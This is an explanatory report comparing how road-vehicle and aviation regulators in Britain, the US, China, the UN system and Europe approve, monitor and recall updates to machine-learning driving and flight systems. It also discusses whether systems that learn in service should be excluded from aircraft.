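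For vehicles in use, the Act lets the regulator demand information, order a company to correct a problem, fine it, or change, suspend or withdraw its authorisation. Withholding safety information or giving false information can be a crime. Under the Act, the detailed rules for updates will come from regulations and the conditions of each authorisation. The higher night speed would probably need a change to those conditions, while the detector alone might need only a notification. As of June 2025, the government planned to allow small commercial pilots from spring 2026 and to implement the full Act in the second half of 2027.

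In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the federal safety standards, and NHTSA does not approve the vehicles before sale. None of the standards yet tests how well an automated system drives. The company could therefore install either version of the update once it was satisfied with its own tests, although states such as California also restrict driverless cars through permits. If the update created a safety defect, the company would have to report it to NHTSA and recall the cars, as Waymo did over school buses. A software recall is usually another update.

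NHTSA depends on hearing about faults quickly. In 2026 it asked to renew its incident-reporting rules for automated vehicles for three years, with fewer requirements and more emphasis on safety-critical information. It also invited comments until July 2027 on topics for new voluntary guidance, including safety cases and improvements after deployment. The global regulation could lead to firmer rules. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each country in the 1998 agreement is expected to start incorporating some or all of it, though a country can decline by giving written reasons. Under self-certification, no federal official would have to accept a safety case before the cars went on sale.

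China controls updates more tightly before release. Its industry ministry's 2021 rules prohibit manufacturers from adding or updating automated driving functions online without approval. Manufacturers must also file their online updates with the authorities. In February 2025 the ministry and the market regulator issued a joint notice on product approval, recalls and online updates, which treats faulty updates more like other defects. A mandatory standard for automated driving, GB 44721:2026, will apply to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types a year later. China's delegate told the UN working group that the national rules follow the draft global regulation but are more detailed.

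| Place | New detector, same speed limit | New detector, higher limit | If the update proves dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries using UN type approval | Manufacturer judges whether it affects the approval | Extended or new approval very likely | Authority can act against the approval |
| Britain, under the full Act | Depends on the conditions of authorisation | Change to the authorisation likely | Regulator can order a correction, fine the company or suspend authorisation |
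| United States | No federal approval | No federal approval; state permits may matter | Recall |
| China | Approval before release | Approval before release | Recall |

Whether it is safer to review updates before release or to release them quickly depends on how many collisions the updates would prevent. Suppose approval takes two months, and one of a company's next 20 updates has a hidden fault that would cause 30 collisions before anyone withdrew it. If reviewers have an even chance of finding the fault, they prevent 15 collisions on average. But if each of the 19 good updates would prevent two collisions a month, the delay leads to 76 more collisions. If each would prevent only one a year, the delay leads to about three, and the reviews are worthwhile. A regulator therefore needs a fast route for urgent fixes and can use a slower one for updates that mainly make journeys quicker.

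### ISO/PAS 8800 and UL 4600

Regulation 156 does not specify how engineers should show that a retrained model is safe. Two voluntary standards give more guidance. ISO/PAS 8800, which the International Organization for Standardization published in December 2024, covers AI in safety-related vehicle functions. Developers who follow it set safety requirements for the model, control the quality of its data, analyse how it could fail, build an assurance argument and plan how to monitor the model in service. If the model encounters conditions that the data did not represent, they have to reassess the argument. If they retrain the model, they have to repeat the work that the change affects.

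UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products that operate without a human driver, requires the developer to build a safety case, support it with evidence, submit it to independent assessment and track safety performance indicators during use. When the model changes, the developer must analyse the effect on the whole safety case, including parts that seem unrelated, and update it. UL 4600 sets no pass mark for driving performance, so the developer must argue for the level of risk it considers acceptable.

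For the night-driving update, a developer following either standard would need to test the detector on people in dark clothing, in rain and on crutches, and would check whether it recognised any group later than it did before the update. The developer would also need to revisit any argument that relied on the 45 km/h limit. If the cars' tyres and brakes had been tested on wet roads only up to that speed, a better detector would not make up for the missing tests at higher speeds.

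### Learned and learning AI in aircraft

Aviation authorities also distinguish between minor and major changes. In Europe, the company proposing a design change classifies it. An approved design organisation can usually approve minor changes itself, but major ones go to EASA. If a company retrained the network that keeps the self-taxiing aircraft near the centreline, it would struggle to justify classifying the change as minor, because bad steering could take the aircraft off the runway.

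The FAA's 2024 roadmap separates "learned" AI, which is static because its training ends before it enters service, from "learning" AI, which is dynamic because it keeps changing while it operates. A network that engineers retrain every year still counts as learned, provided each version stays fixed in flight. The FAA wants to gain experience with static systems first, starting with uses where a failure would do little harm.

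EASA has set a similar limit. The second issue of its guidance on machine learning, from March 2024, covers AI that assists people or works with them as part of a team, but not online learning. In November 2025 EASA proposed turning this guidance into detailed specifications that companies could use to show compliance. The proposal was a substantial step towards approving AI in aircraft, but it did not provide a way to approve systems that learn in flight.

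A joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE, which both write technical standards for aviation, is working within the same limit to develop a standard process for machine-learning systems. The standard, called ARP6983 by SAE and ED-324 by EUROCAE, was still in preparation in 2025. It concentrates on models that developers train offline and then freeze. Its users would have to show how they chose the data, trained the model and transferred it to the aircraft's computer without changing its behaviour. These steps replace some of the tracing from requirements to code that is impossible with a neural network.

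### Why aviation approves first and road regulators watch

For a large passenger aircraft, a catastrophic failure must be extremely improbable, which engineers usually take to mean less than once in a billion flight hours. By the zero-failure rule used for the hospital robots, showing this in service would take three billion flight hours without such a failure. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need 1,000 years to fly that long. Aviation authorities therefore have to rely on evidence about the design, including analysis, separate backup systems and strict control of development.

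At an average speed of 30 miles an hour, there is about one death on American roads for every three million hours of driving, over 300 times the rate of the aviation target. The comparison is loose, because the aviation target applies to each type of failure and the road figure covers deaths from every cause. But the gap still explains why road regulators can learn more than aviation regulators from vehicles already in service. Crashes are common enough for a serious problem to show up in a large fleet, and regulators can compare the fleet's record with that of human drivers. Proving a low death rate still takes an enormous number of miles.

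Road and aviation regulators differ in emphasis, with road regulators increasingly wanting a safety case before approval and aviation authorities drawing heavily on experience in service. Under EASA rules, for example, a company must normally report an occurrence within 72 hours of identifying that it may lead to an unsafe condition. Authorities can then order every operator of that type of aircraft to inspect or modify it. But they use such reports mainly to correct approved designs, and would not normally let passengers fly on an unproven design as a way to collect the missing evidence.

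An aircraft designer could in principle meet the target with a learned component that falls far short of it alone. If the component gave a dangerous command once in 10,000 hours, and a separate monitor failed to stop one in 100,000 of those commands, a dangerous command would get through once in a billion hours. Each figure is far easier to test than the combined one. As with the hospital robots, though, further learning could produce new mistakes that the monitor was worse at stopping.

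### Whether to keep online learning out of aircraft

Besides the difficulty of testing, another argument for excluding systems that learn in service is that type approval assumes findings about one aircraft apply to the others. If 300 aircraft each learned from their own flights, an inspection order based on a fault in one might miss the same fault in another, or ground 299 that didn't have it. After an accident, investigators would also have to recover the exact parameters the system was using at the time. Japan has raised similar concerns about reproducing the decisions of end-to-end driving models, which can be hard to explain even if the models don't learn in service.

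Pilots also need aircraft that behave as they were trained to expect, whereas NASA's F-15 pilots had to adapt to a controller that kept changing. An airline can teach its crews about a yearly update before they fly with it, but not about something the aircraft learned that morning. Retraining the system on the ground can provide much of the benefit of learning in flight, since an airline can pool recordings from every flight and the manufacturer can test the result.

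Critics can reply that exclusion only postpones the problem. Developers will want to release new versions more often to keep up with changes in airports, weather and sensors. If they move from yearly to weekly releases, with software running most of the tests, an authority won't be able to examine each version closely. It will have to judge the process that produces them, as the Netherlands proposes for cars, and that is close to the problem online learning presents. Exclusion also prevents anyone from gaining operating experience, and the lack of that experience helped block certification of adaptive controllers.

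The boundary between learning and calibration is also hard to draw. A system that corrects for a drifting sensor changes its own parameters in service, and few people would want to prohibit that. The UN delegates will face the same difficulty when they discuss car software that adapts its parameters. A rule against "learning" could lead companies to describe the same behaviour as calibration. Authorities would do better to consider how far a parameter can move and whether the developer has shown that every permitted value is safe.

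Retraining on the ground also can't help an aircraft that loses part of its tail in flight, because its controller has to adapt within seconds. This is the strongest reason to continue research, but it does little to justify letting routine systems learn. Such damage is rare, and a controller that learned continually could cause trouble on ordinary flights. Designers could keep adaptation switched off until a separate system detected severe damage, but they would then have to show that adaptation would not switch on by mistake.

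Excluding systems that keep learning is reasonable for now where learning the wrong thing could cause a crash. It is harder to justify for functions that don't affect safety, such as predicting how much coffee passengers will drink. An airline could let such a system learn on board, log every change, and compare the system with a frozen copy. This would give authorities practice in inspecting aircraft that no longer run identical software, though it would not prove that a learning flight controller was safe.
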